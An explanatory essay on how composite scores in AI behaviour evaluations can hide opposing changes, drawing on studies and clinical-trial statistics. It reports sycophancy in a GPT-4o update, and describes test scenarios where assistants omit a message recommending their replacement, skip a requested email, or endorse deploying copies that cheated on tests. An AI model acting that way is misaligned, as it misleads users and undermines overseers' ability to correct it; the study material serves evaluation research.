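On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A scale with separate facets might have distinguished these behaviours.

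OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users, measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the positive results from users. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

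The update also changed a composite used in training. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, and this time it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Adding a term to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same.

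OpenAI gave no figures, so it is unclear whether opposing effects cancelled out in the user trial. Users may have disliked the flattery but liked other improvements more, or they may have liked being flattered. The second explanation fits better with OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If it is right, the votes measured users' preferences accurately, and only a separate test of sycophancy would have exposed the problem. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

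### The case for a single preference score

It is still useful to ask people which answer they prefer overall. Anyone choosing an assistant has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and a preference vote records the result. The vote can also reflect qualities that no evaluator thought to list. And the developer doesn't have to choose weights, which might favour whatever its own model does well. If a new version scores higher on all six parts of helpfulness but loses 60% of votes to the old one, the developer has probably missed something important.

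A vote is good evidence of which answer these voters prefer on these prompts, which a developer needs to know when choosing which of two versions to release. But it doesn't show what changed between the versions, and it can't reward accuracy that voters fail to notice. It also leaves out the interests of people who don't vote. Someone who asks for help with a fraud will prefer the assistant that helps, even though that harms the victim.

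Votes on single answers can also miss effects that build up over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback.

A tie can mean that users don't care about a change or that they disagree strongly about it. If half want brief answers and half want detailed ones, an update that makes answers longer may win exactly half the votes. OpenAI concluded that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week, and said it was working on letting users choose between several personalities.

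## Averages over models, languages and prompts

Splitting a composite into its factors doesn't help much if a team then averages each factor over models that responded in opposite ways. Suppose a developer gives two assistants the same new system prompt and measures the change in each factor in points.

| | Acting unasked | Pushing back | Average of the two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +10 | +10 | +10 |
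| Model B | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Average of the two models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row reports each factor separately but shows no change. The right-hand column averages the factors together, yet it shows that the prompt made one assistant bolder and the other more timid. If both models had gained 10 points on acting unasked and lost 10 on pushing back, the right-hand column would be all zeros and the bottom row would show the change. If model A had changed by +10 and −10 on the two factors while model B changed by −10 and +10, every average would be zero.

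Evaluators also average over languages, test situations and prompt wordings, and any of these averages can hide a change in the same way.

### A change of units that changed behaviour

The prisoner's dilemma study by Han and colleagues, the first section's example of a flat average, varied models, languages and prompts together. In each game, two copies of the same model play ten rounds. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, lists the penalty for each pair of choices and tells each player to keep its own total low. Han and colleagues ran 40 games for every combination of five models, five languages and ten payoff scales, 10,000 in total. The largest penalty ranges from 0.1 at the smallest scale to 10,000 at the largest.

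In theory, rescaling the penalties should not affect a player who cares only about them, just as converting pounds into pence would not. The crime story doesn't scale with the penalties, so a model that responds to the story could depart from this prediction without being irrational. Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For each of the five models, shuffling almost never produced a range of cooperation rates as wide as the real one. The ranking of models also depended on the scale. Grok was the least cooperative of the five at the smallest scale and the most cooperative at twice the standard scale.

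The table shows how far cooperation changed between the smallest scale and the standard one, in percentage points.

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +9 | +41 | −20 | −5 | +74 | +20 |
| French | −28 | −20 | −13 | −4 | +34 | −6 |
| Vietnamese | +9 | +1 | +9 | −7 | +73 | +17 |
| Chinese | +16 | +25 | +1 | −5 | +15 | +10 |
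| Arabic | +16 | +22 | +13 | −10 | +72 | +23 |
| Average | +4 | +14 | −2 | −6 | +54 | +13 |

Gemini's cooperation fell by 20 points in English and rose by 13 in Arabic, although its average suggests that the change of units had no effect. Claude's average change is small because a large fall in French offset rises in the other four languages. Four of the five models became less cooperative in French, by an average of 16 points, but Grok's rise reduced the average fall across all five to 6 points.

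Each figure compares two sets of only 40 games, so changes of less than about ten points could be chance. The prompts also differ in more than language, because the Chinese and Arabic versions list penalties but then tell the player to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this mistake from an earlier study, and therefore treat the five versions as five different prompts.

### How much of the effect the models share

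Han and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation among the 250 average cooperation rates is associated with each part of the design. Differences between models account for 45.4%. Payoff scale accounts for 5.8%, and the interaction between model and scale, which is how much the effect of scale differs between models, accounts for 17.9%. The average curve over all five models shows the overall effect of scale but hides this interaction.

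The contrast is sharper for language, whose shared effect accounts for 1.5% of the variation and whose interaction with the model accounts for 17.0%. No language makes these models much more cooperative in general, but the choice of language can greatly change how cooperative a particular model is.

The shared effect of scale comes largely from Grok. Without Grok, it drops to 0.9% and is no longer statistically significant. The other four models' rates have an average range of 15 percentage points when each model is taken separately, but a range of 6 when the models are averaged together. Some of that shrinkage is noise averaging out, because the highest and lowest of ten measured rates always differ a little. In a separate test on individual games, the four models' average still varied with scale by more than chance would likely produce. This is compatible with the non-significant result,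 because a shift of a few points is easy to detect with 8,000 games but doesn't stand out from the much larger differences in how each model responds in each language.

Two models' curves can be negatively correlated and still cancel little when averaged. Qwen's curve correlates at −0.71 with Grok's, but Qwen's cooperation varied by only 10 points, too little to offset much of Grok's rise.

The average also depends on which models are in the study. Han and colleagues ran a sixth model, an older Gemini whose cooperation varied by 7 points, and including it lowers the range of the average from 15 points to 12.5. An average over models makes most sense for someone who deals with all of them, such as a regulator estimating an effect across a whole market, and it should then be weighted by how much people use each model. A company that runs one model in French needs that model's French results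 instead.

### One instruction with opposite effects

Each player in these games also received one line about its character, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, Claude cooperated 22 points less when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. At the other eight scales, it cooperated 21 points more. Averaging the two ranges with equal weight would make the instruction appear to have almost no effect.

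Averaging over models can also hide opposing effects. At the eight larger scales, calling the player cooperative raised cooperation by 21 points in Claude and 22 in Gemini, hardly affected GPT, and lowered cooperation by 30 points in Grok and 68 in Qwen. The average is a fall of 11 points, which matches none of them. At the small scales, the same instruction raised cooperation by 58 points in the older of two Gemini models and lowered it by 46 in the newer one.

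Han and colleagues suspect that the crime story caused the results in Qwen and Grok. In that story, "cooperate" can mean cooperating with a partner in crime or with the police, and these two models may have taken it in the second sense. If so, the opposite signs come from two readings of an ambiguous instruction and are weak evidence of how cooperative the models are.

### Measuring effects model by model

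In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied what makes language models more or less likely to act in ways people would disapprove of. They built 11 simulated workplace tasks. In one, an assistant selects Slack messages for a chief executive and can leave out a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently and at random, including whether the assistant's goal conflicts with the company's, whether somebody will review its actions, and how much irrelevant material surrounds the task. They call these features "factors", meaning possible causes of behaviour rather than dimensions of it. The study covered 23 models and more than 628,000 runs. They expressed each effect as a change in the odds of misbehaviour. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from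 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so effects can be compared between models that rarely misbehave and models that often do.

The results for irrelevant material show why it helps to estimate effects for each model. When Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by capability, the effect of this material on misbehaviour seemed to follow a trend from the weakest group to the strongest. The results for individual models suggested that the effect depended on the developer instead. Irrelevant material increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, made almost no difference in Google's and had mixed effects in OpenAI's. The apparent trend arose because three of the five models in the weakest group were Meta's and three of the six in the strongest were Anthropic's.

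Pooling results across models and tasks is safer when the effects point in the same direction. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 pairs of model and task. Of the clear effects of a stated goal or a conflict of goals, 92% were increases in misbehaviour.

The result is harder to interpret for another feature, whether the forbidden action would achieve anything. Its average effect was small, which the researchers take as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive these models' misbehaviour. But its clear effects were less consistent in direction, so the small average could partly reflect models responding in opposite ways. The inconsistency could also be due to chance, since 253 regressions would produce about a dozen false positives at the usual 5% threshold.

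Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both misbehaved in 22% of their runs overall, but their rates differed widely on individual tasks. In a task about buying computer chips, Haiku 4.5 failed to send an email its user had asked for in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4. In another task, the assistant reviewed transcripts in which copies of itself had cheated on tests. Sonnet 4 recommended deployment anyway in 52% of runs, and Haiku 4.5 in fewer than 1%. The totals match partly by accident, because the researchers collected different numbers of runs for different tasks.

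### Circular analysis

The first versions of these tasks typically produced no misbehaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust them until some appeared. Such adjustments can easily bias a comparison. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario in which a model faces shutdown until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers chose the wording for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour with the threat in place.

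Järviniemi and colleagues call this *circular analysis*. To limit it, they tested each adjustment on random combinations of the 12 features and on randomly chosen models, so that the tuning wouldn't favour any one condition. This protects the comparisons between conditions fairly well, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make the tasks typical of ordinary use.

### Sixteen languages sorted by their own results

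Circularity can also enter when researchers sort models or languages into groups. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that safety instructions made groups of AI agents behave better in some languages and worse in others, and calls the second result "alignment backfire". Ten agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, play people confined in a facility that puts them under increasingly abusive pressure. None, some or all of them receive the safety instructions. Fukui scores each run with a composite of three standardised counts:

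collective pathology = internal monologue + sexual content − protective speech

In the first study, giving all ten agents the instructions lowered this index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. In the second study, the index rose in eight of the 16 languages and fell in the other eight.

Fukui put each language in an "up" or a "down" group according to the sign of its change, then tested whether the two groups differed in that same change. They did, with p < 0.001 and d = 2.66, but splitting by sign guarantees that every change in the "up" group is larger than every change in the "down" group. If the 16 changes were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, this split would typically produce a d of about 2.65, so the test is no evidence that there are two kinds of language.

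A fair test would sort the languages using one set of runs and compare them on another. Fukui came close by registering the groups before collecting new runs in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the agents had the instructions. In the registered test, the trends differed between the two groups (p = 0.0003), but Fukui doesn't say whether the test excluded the runs used to define the groups.

The published averages allow a rough check of the new runs by themselves. Between 30% and 70%, the index rose by an average of 0.11 in the "up" languages and fell by an average of 0.10 in the "down" languages, and 12 of the 16 languages moved in the direction expected for their group. But with only eight languages in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.4), so the new runs are only weak evidence for Fukui's conclusion.

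Some languages could easily have been placed in the other group. Fukui's table gives the change for Italian as +1.52, but the averages in the same row are −0.370 without the instructions and −0.358 with them, a rise of only 0.01. Other entries in that column also don't match the averages in their rows. The reported d of 2.66 matches the differences between the averages, so the error seems to be in the printed column, not in the test.

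### The part that drove the split

The index also has the problem that the earlier sections described. The table shows the average change in each part, in standard deviations.

| Part of the index | "Up" languages | "Down" languages |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monologue | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual content | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Protective speech | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| Whole index | +0.19 | −0.53 |

In the "up" languages, sexual content fell and protective speech rose slightly, as intended. The index rose only because internal monologue, which the software detects from brackets and asterisks, increased by more than the other two parts improved. Whether the instructions backfired therefore depends on whether internal monologue is a bad sign. Fukui, a psychiatrist, interprets it as withdrawal from the group, but it could equally be an agent thinking before it answers.

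Fukui also tried 27 sets of weights for the three parts, and the groups differed significantly with all of them. But the original index still defined the groups, so this check can't remove the circularity.

The first study's comparison of English and Japanese is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the grouping. In English, the index fell in all three models Fukui tested, although the fall in one of them could be chance. In Japanese, it fell slightly in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next and rose only in Llama, where it rose again in two later sets of runs. The reversal in Llama is plausibly real, but language may not be the cause. The safety instructions were always in English, so the agents in the Japanese runs had to apply English instructions to a Japanese conversation.

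## Testing and reporting each factor

Fukui's test was circular because Fukui grouped the languages by their results. A team that splits a composite into factors can make the same mistake, for instance by reversing the signs of factors after seeing which ones fall. It can avoid this by writing a plan before the first run and testing every factor in it.

### Before the run

The plan lists the factors, chosen with the checks described earlier, and the items in each. It also gives the scoring direction of every item, the weight of each factor in the composite, the number of cases and the smallest effect that matters. That threshold should depend on what would make a difference to users, not on what the test can detect. Suppose the team decides that a change of 0.2 standard deviations on any factor would matter.

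According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the main reporting standard for randomised medical trials, researchers should define each outcome fully enough for others to use it. They should state what they measured, what figure each participant contributed, how they combined the figures and when they took the measurement. In an evaluation of an AI assistant, this means specifying the conversations, the rater, the score for each run and the exact version of the model.

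Testing four factors takes more cases than testing one, because the team has to guard against false positives. If it tests each factor at the 1.25% level instead of 5%, it needs about 22.3/d² cases per arm, up from 15.7/d², for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For an effect of 0.3, that is about 250 cases per arm instead of 175. To show that a factor has not changed, the team needs about 430 cases per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a change of 0.2 in either direction, assuming the true change is zero.

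The team should also stop collecting data at the point set in the plan. According to the CONSORT guide, checking a trial's results at five interim points, each time at the 5% level, raises the false-positive rate to about 19%. A team that checks the scores every evening and stops when one becomes significant also raises its false-positive rate.

More runs can't make up for too few conversations. If all the runs use the same twenty conversations, the standard errors reflect how much the results vary between runs, but not how much they would vary with other conversations.

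### Testing the effects together

In the four-factor example, the update raised acting unasked by 0.6 standard deviations and persistence by 0.5, and lowered pushing back by 0.4 and volunteering opinions by 0.5. Suppose these estimates come from 200 runs of each version. The standard error of each effect is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the z-scores (effects divided by their standard errors) are 6, 5, −4 and −5. The composite's z-score is only 0.73, with a p-value of about 0.47.

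The composite's effect of 0.07 has a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.27. The interval includes rises larger than 0.2, so the team can't claim that even the composite stayed the same.

A *joint Wald test* asks whether all four true effects could be zero. It combines the estimates into one statistic,

W = δ′V⁻¹δ

where δ is the list of four effects and V is the matrix of their variances and covariances. If the estimates were independent, W would simply be the sum of the squared z-scores, which is 36 + 25 + 16 + 25 = 102. With every pair of factors correlated at 0.3, it is

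W = (102 − 0.158 × 2²) / 0.7 = 144.8

The 2 is the sum of the z-scores, and the 0.158 is 0.3 / (1 + 3 × 0.3). If nothing had changed, W would follow a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time.

The correlation raises W here because positively correlated factors tend to rise and fall together by chance, so chance is less likely to move them in opposite directions. If all four factors had risen by the same amounts, W would have been 55.5.

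The next step is to test whether the four effects are equal. The test statistic is (102 − 2²/4) / 0.7 = 144.3, with 3 degrees of freedom, and values above 7.8 are significant at the 5% level. The remaining 0.5 of the joint statistic is the square of the composite's z-score. The joint statistic splits into these two parts because the weights, standard errors and correlations are all equal. The composite therefore captures less than half a percent of the evidence that the assistant changed. It would have captured 95% if all four factors had risen.

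Most statistical software can run the equality test as a *treatment-by-factor interaction*. The analyst makes a table with one row for each factor in each run (1,600 rows) and fits a regression that lets the effect of the update differ between factors. The regression must account for the correlation between the four rows from each run. If the analyst treats the rows as independent, the equality statistic drops from 144 to 101, and the composite's z-score rises from 0.73 to 1.

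This test is needed even when one factor's change is significant and the other's isn't. Suppose one factor rises by 0.25 (p = 0.01) and another by 0.15 (p = 0.13). The difference between the two increases is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.12, so there is no good evidence that the update affected the factors differently. The CONSORT guide warns against comparing p-values across patient subgroups in the same way and recommends a test of interaction.

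### Testing for opposite signs

The equality test can be significant even if no factor fell. With z-scores of 6, 5, 1 and 1, its statistic would be 29.6, yet the composite would rise by 0.47, which is the correct direction of change.

In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for whether a treatment helps some groups of patients and harms others, a pattern they call a qualitative interaction. If the effects differ only in size, they call it a non-crossover interaction, which they consider usually less important in medicine.

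Their test adds up the squared z-scores separately for the positive and negative effects, which gives 61 and 41 in the example. If all the true effects had the same sign, at least one sum should be small, so the test compares the smaller sum with a critical value. For four groups at the 5% level, that value is about 5.4, so 41 is very strong evidence that the true effects differ in sign.

However, the test assumes that the estimates are independent. This is reasonable for groups of patients, since each patient belongs to only one group. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, describes a version for separate groups like these. Held's *gailSimon* provides an R function that takes only the effects and their standard errors, so users can't enter correlations between the estimates.

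The four estimates for the assistant come from the same runs. When factors correlate positively, several can fall together by chance, which makes false positives more common. With four almost perfectly correlated factors, a test at the 5% level could give a false positive about 9% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises the false positive rate less, and the test statistic of 41 is so far above the critical value that the conclusion still holds.

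In a closer case, the team can simulate a critical value with the right correlations. A simpler method is to widen each factor's interval from 95% to 98.75%, which here means the estimate plus or minus 0.25. If one interval then lies entirely above zero and another entirely below, the team can claim opposite signs with at most a 5% risk of error, whatever the correlations. In the example, the interval for acting unasked is 0.35 to 0.85 and the interval for volunteering opinions is −0.75 to −0.25, so the team can make the claim. This method is less sensitive when several factors each fall by a little.

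The sign test is also less vulnerable to noisy measurement than the equality test. A true shift of 0.5 standard deviations will appear as about 0.47 on a subscale with a reliability of 0.87 (meaning that 87% of the variation in scores isn't noise), and about 0.35 on one with a reliability of 0.5. Noise of this kind can therefore make two equal shifts look unequal, but it doesn't turn a rise into a fall.

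### Correcting for several tests

If a team runs four independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 19% chance of at least one false positive. *Holm's correction* keeps this chance at or below 5%, even when the tests are correlated. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/4, the second with 0.05/3, the third with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

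Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. The first is below 0.0125 and the second is below 0.0167, but the third is above 0.025, so only the first two factors count as changed. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.0125, would count only the first as changed.

A composite needs no such correction because it is tested only once. *The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes*, a review of the literature on trial methods, lists this as an advantage of composites, along with greater statistical power and smaller samples. But as the four-factor example showed, the gain in power depends on the parts moving in the same direction.

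### The finished table

The CONSORT guide recommends reporting each group's result, the effect size and its confidence interval for every outcome. The table gives these for the example, on a scale where the old version has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 on every factor. The p-values for the four factors are adjusted using Holm's correction.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Effect (d) | 95% interval | p |
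|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting unasked | 50 | 56 | +0.60 | +0.40 to +0.80 | < 0.001 |
| Persisting past obstacles | 50 | 55 | +0.50 | +0.30 to +0.70 | < 0.001 |
| Pushing back | 50 | 46 | −0.40 | −0.60 to −0.20 | < 0.001 |
| Volunteering opinions | 50 | 45 | −0.50 | −0.70 to −0.30 | < 0.001 |
| Composite (equal weights) | 50 | 50.5 | +0.07 | −0.12 to +0.27 | 0.47 |

A two-sentence summary could read:

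> The update made the assistant act without being asked and persist past obstacles more often, and push back and volunteer opinions less often. Each behaviour changed by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. The composite score hardly moved because these changes offset each other, so its stability is not evidence that the assistant behaves as it did before.

The team should also publish the correlations between the factors. Readers who disagree with the weights can then calculate the composite's effect and interval using their own weights.

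### Is a subscale worth reporting?

Reporting subscales helps only if they add information to the total. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposes a way to check this for educational tests. A candidate's true subscore is the average subscore they would get over endless equivalent tests. Under this criterion, an observed subscore adds value if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does.

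The measure of prediction is a squared correlation. For the subscore itself, this equals its reliability, R. For a total of four equally reliable subscales, whose true scores all correlate at ρ, it is

R(1 + 3ρ)² / (4(1 + 3ρR))

The table applies this to four versions of the assistant test, in which items of the same factor correlate at 0.4.

| Items per subscale | Correlation between true scores | Subscale's figure | Total's figure | Does the subscale add value? |
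|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.89 | No |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.81 | No |

A subscale with only three items is worth reporting if its factor is distinct enough, but a ten-item subscale with a reliability of 0.87 may not be if the other subscales measure almost the same thing.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, estimate the ratio of the two figures as 1.15 + 0.5r₁ − 0.67r₂, where r₁ is the subscale's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for noise. A result above 1 favours reporting the subscale. The equation gives the right answer for all four rows of the table, although it puts the first ratio at 1.3 when the actual value is almost 2.

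*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no subscore that added value beyond the total score. In an exam for trainee teachers with 30 questions per subject, only the mathematics subscore added value (0.85 against 0.76 for the total). The figures for science were 0.72 against 0.79. As a rough guide, exam subscores need about 20 questions each and a correlation with one another below 0.85 after correcting for noise.

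Sinharay and colleagues also split the mathematics and science parts of this exam into three short versions, each with ten questions per subject. On the first version, 373 candidates scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science. Only about half of them did better in science than in mathematics on each of the other two versions, so telling them they were stronger in science based on the first version would have been little better than guessing.

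Shorter subscales can work when each item carries more information than a right or wrong answer. Gardner (2022), in *Evaluating When Subscores Can Have Value in Psychological and Health Applications*, simulated questionnaires with five-point answers and got reliabilities of 0.74 from four items and 0.85 from eight. Gardner compares subscores with the raw total and concludes that they are worth using even when the underlying traits correlate at 0.9. But in the same simulation, at that correlation, an estimate that adjusted the total to predict the subscore, as Haberman's criterion does, had a smaller error than the four-item subscore (1.34 against 1.64).

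The figures in this comparison are estimates, so a subscale can pass or fail by chance. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test the difference statistically. This would be especially useful for a benchmark that covers only 20 or 30 models.

Haberman's criterion is suitable for a published profile of each model, because it depends on how well a score distinguishes one case from another. It is less suitable for deciding whether to compare a factor before and after an update, since factors that correlate across models can still change differently when a model is updated. With 200 runs per version, the interval for each effect already shows how much random error remains.

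Averaging over many runs makes a subscale score more precise, but it can't make the subscale measure something separate if its items don't. Sinharay and colleagues warn against assuming that errors cancel out in group averages, and point to cases where institutions' average subscores gave no information beyond the average total.

Gardner recommends *augmented* subscores, as do Sinharay and colleagues. These combine a subscore with the total to estimate one person's true score more accurately. They are risky for measuring the effects of an update because they rely on the factors varying together as they usually do. In the last row of the table, augmentation would shrink an observed rise of 0.6 on acting unasked to 0.18 and a fall of 0.5 on volunteering opinions to 0.06, removing most of the opposing movement the team was trying to detect.

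### Composite outcomes in clinical trials

Medical researchers have clear rules for reporting composite outcomes but often break them. Under the CONSORT guide, they should describe every component as a secondary outcome and report an effect and an interval for each. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, an extension for trials that use indirect measures such as blood pressure, adds that the component results should preferably be in the main text, not an appendix.

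In 2010, Cordoba and colleagues reviewed 40 trials with composite outcomes. According to *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*, 24 of the 40 reported results for both the composite and its components. Thirteen defined the composite inconsistently within the same paper. Of the 16 trials with a significant composite result, 11 had abstracts that wrongly implied an effect on the most important component. A more recent review, *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials*, found complete component results in 65% of trials.

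A team that reports each component separately can be tempted to emphasise whichever one came out well. Choosing the components in advance and publishing every score makes this harder, but the team still decides which score to put in the headline.

In a trial run by the Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, a composite measure stayed flat while its components moved in opposite directions. *Effects of Conjugated Equine Estrogen in Postmenopausal Women With Hysterectomy* (Women's Health Initiative Steering Committee, 2004) describes the trial, in which 10,739 women aged 50 to 79 took either oestrogen or a placebo. Researchers followed them for an average of 6.8 years. The composite, called the "global index", recorded the first time each woman had any of seven events.

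In the table, a hazard ratio above 1 means the event was more common with oestrogen. The last column is the difference in events per 10,000 women per year.

| Event | Oestrogen (5,310 women) | Placebo (5,429 women) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 177 | 199 | 0.91 (0.75–1.12) | −5 |
| Stroke | 158 | 118 | 1.39 (1.10–1.77) | +12 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 48 | 37 | 1.34 (0.87–2.06) | +3 |
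| Breast cancer | 94 | 124 | 0.77 (0.59–1.01) | −7 |
| Colorectal cancer | 61 | 58 | 1.08 (0.75–1.55) | +1 |
| Hip fracture | 38 | 64 | 0.61 (0.41–0.91) | −6 |
| Death from other causes | 193 | 185 | 1.08 (0.88–1.32) | +3 |
| Global index | 692 | 705 | 1.01 (0.91–1.12) | +2 |

The increases add up to 19 and the decreases to 18, so the index barely changed. It also gave a hip fracture the same weight as a death, and a woman who broke her hip and later had a stroke counted only once.

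The evidence for the two clearest effects is weaker after correction for multiple tests. The adjusted intervals are 0.97 to 1.99 for stroke and 0.33 to 1.11 for hip fracture, and both include 1. The benefit for bones is still convincing, because fractures of all kinds, counted separately, fell by 30% (adjusted interval 0.59 to 0.83). The stroke result is more borderline, although a sister trial of oestrogen with progestin had found a similar risk.

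The original plan was to consider stopping early if one disease crossed a set boundary and the index supported the overall direction of the effect. In February 2004 the US National Institutes of Health ended the treatment before stroke had crossed its boundary and with no clear sign of harm in the index. It decided that healthy women in a prevention trial should not bear the extra risk of stroke when the remaining months of treatment were unlikely to show either that oestrogen protected the heart or that it raised the risk of breast cancer. In the final data, stroke was just past its boundary.

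The index was still useful because it supported the conclusion that doctors should not recommend oestrogen to women in general to prevent chronic disease. But a woman with fragile bones and a low risk of stroke needs the separate results for each outcome.

*A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports hazard ratios of 1.35 for stroke and 0.67 for hip fracture over the full treatment period. Over 13 years, including the time after treatment stopped, only the reduction in breast cancer was significant, and the differences in stroke and hip fracture were not.

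### When a decision needs one number

A buyer eventually has to choose one assistant, and a developer has to decide whether to release an update. The table shows four invented assistants' scores, from 0 to 100, on four behaviours. The buyer in this example wants more of all four.

| Assistant | Acting unasked | Persisting | Pushing back | Volunteering opinions | Average, equal weights | Average, pushing back doubled |
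|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 70 | 40 | 52 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 56 | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 80 | 65 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 52.5 | 53.0 |

One option is to publish a weighted average and show how the ranking changes with the weights. Assistant A ranks first with equal weights, but C overtakes it if pushing back counts just over 10% more than each of the other factors. The average therefore gives a buyer who is unsure of the weights to within 10% no good reason to prefer A to C. If A had stayed first under every set of weights the buyer considered reasonable, the exact weights wouldn't have mattered.

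Evaluators can also set a minimum for each factor. With a minimum of 55, only B qualifies, even though it has a lower equal-weight average than A and C. This suits behaviours where a serious weakness is unacceptable, because a high score on one factor can't make up for a low score on another. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind when it decided to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

However, noise in the scores can change whether an assistant meets a minimum. If B's score of 56 has a standard error of 2, its true score could easily be below 55. If the errors are independent, an assistant whose true scores are one standard error above the minimum on all four factors will score below at least one minimum about half the time. The buyer should test borderline assistants again before rejecting them.

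The buyer can also avoid weights and minimums by removing only the *dominated* assistants. An assistant is dominated if another is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. Here that removes D, which B beats on all four factors. This method makes few assumptions but often leaves a long list. Out of ten assistants whose scores on different factors are unrelated, typically about three will remain with two factors and about seven with four.

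These rules can be combined. A buyer can remove dominated assistants, set minimums for the one or two behaviours that matter most and use weights to choose among the rest. A developer can apply a similar rule to an update, such as not releasing it if the score for pushing back falls by more than 0.2 standard deviations. The update in the four-factor example would fail that rule regardless of its composite score, because the interval for pushing back runs from −0.60 to −0.20.
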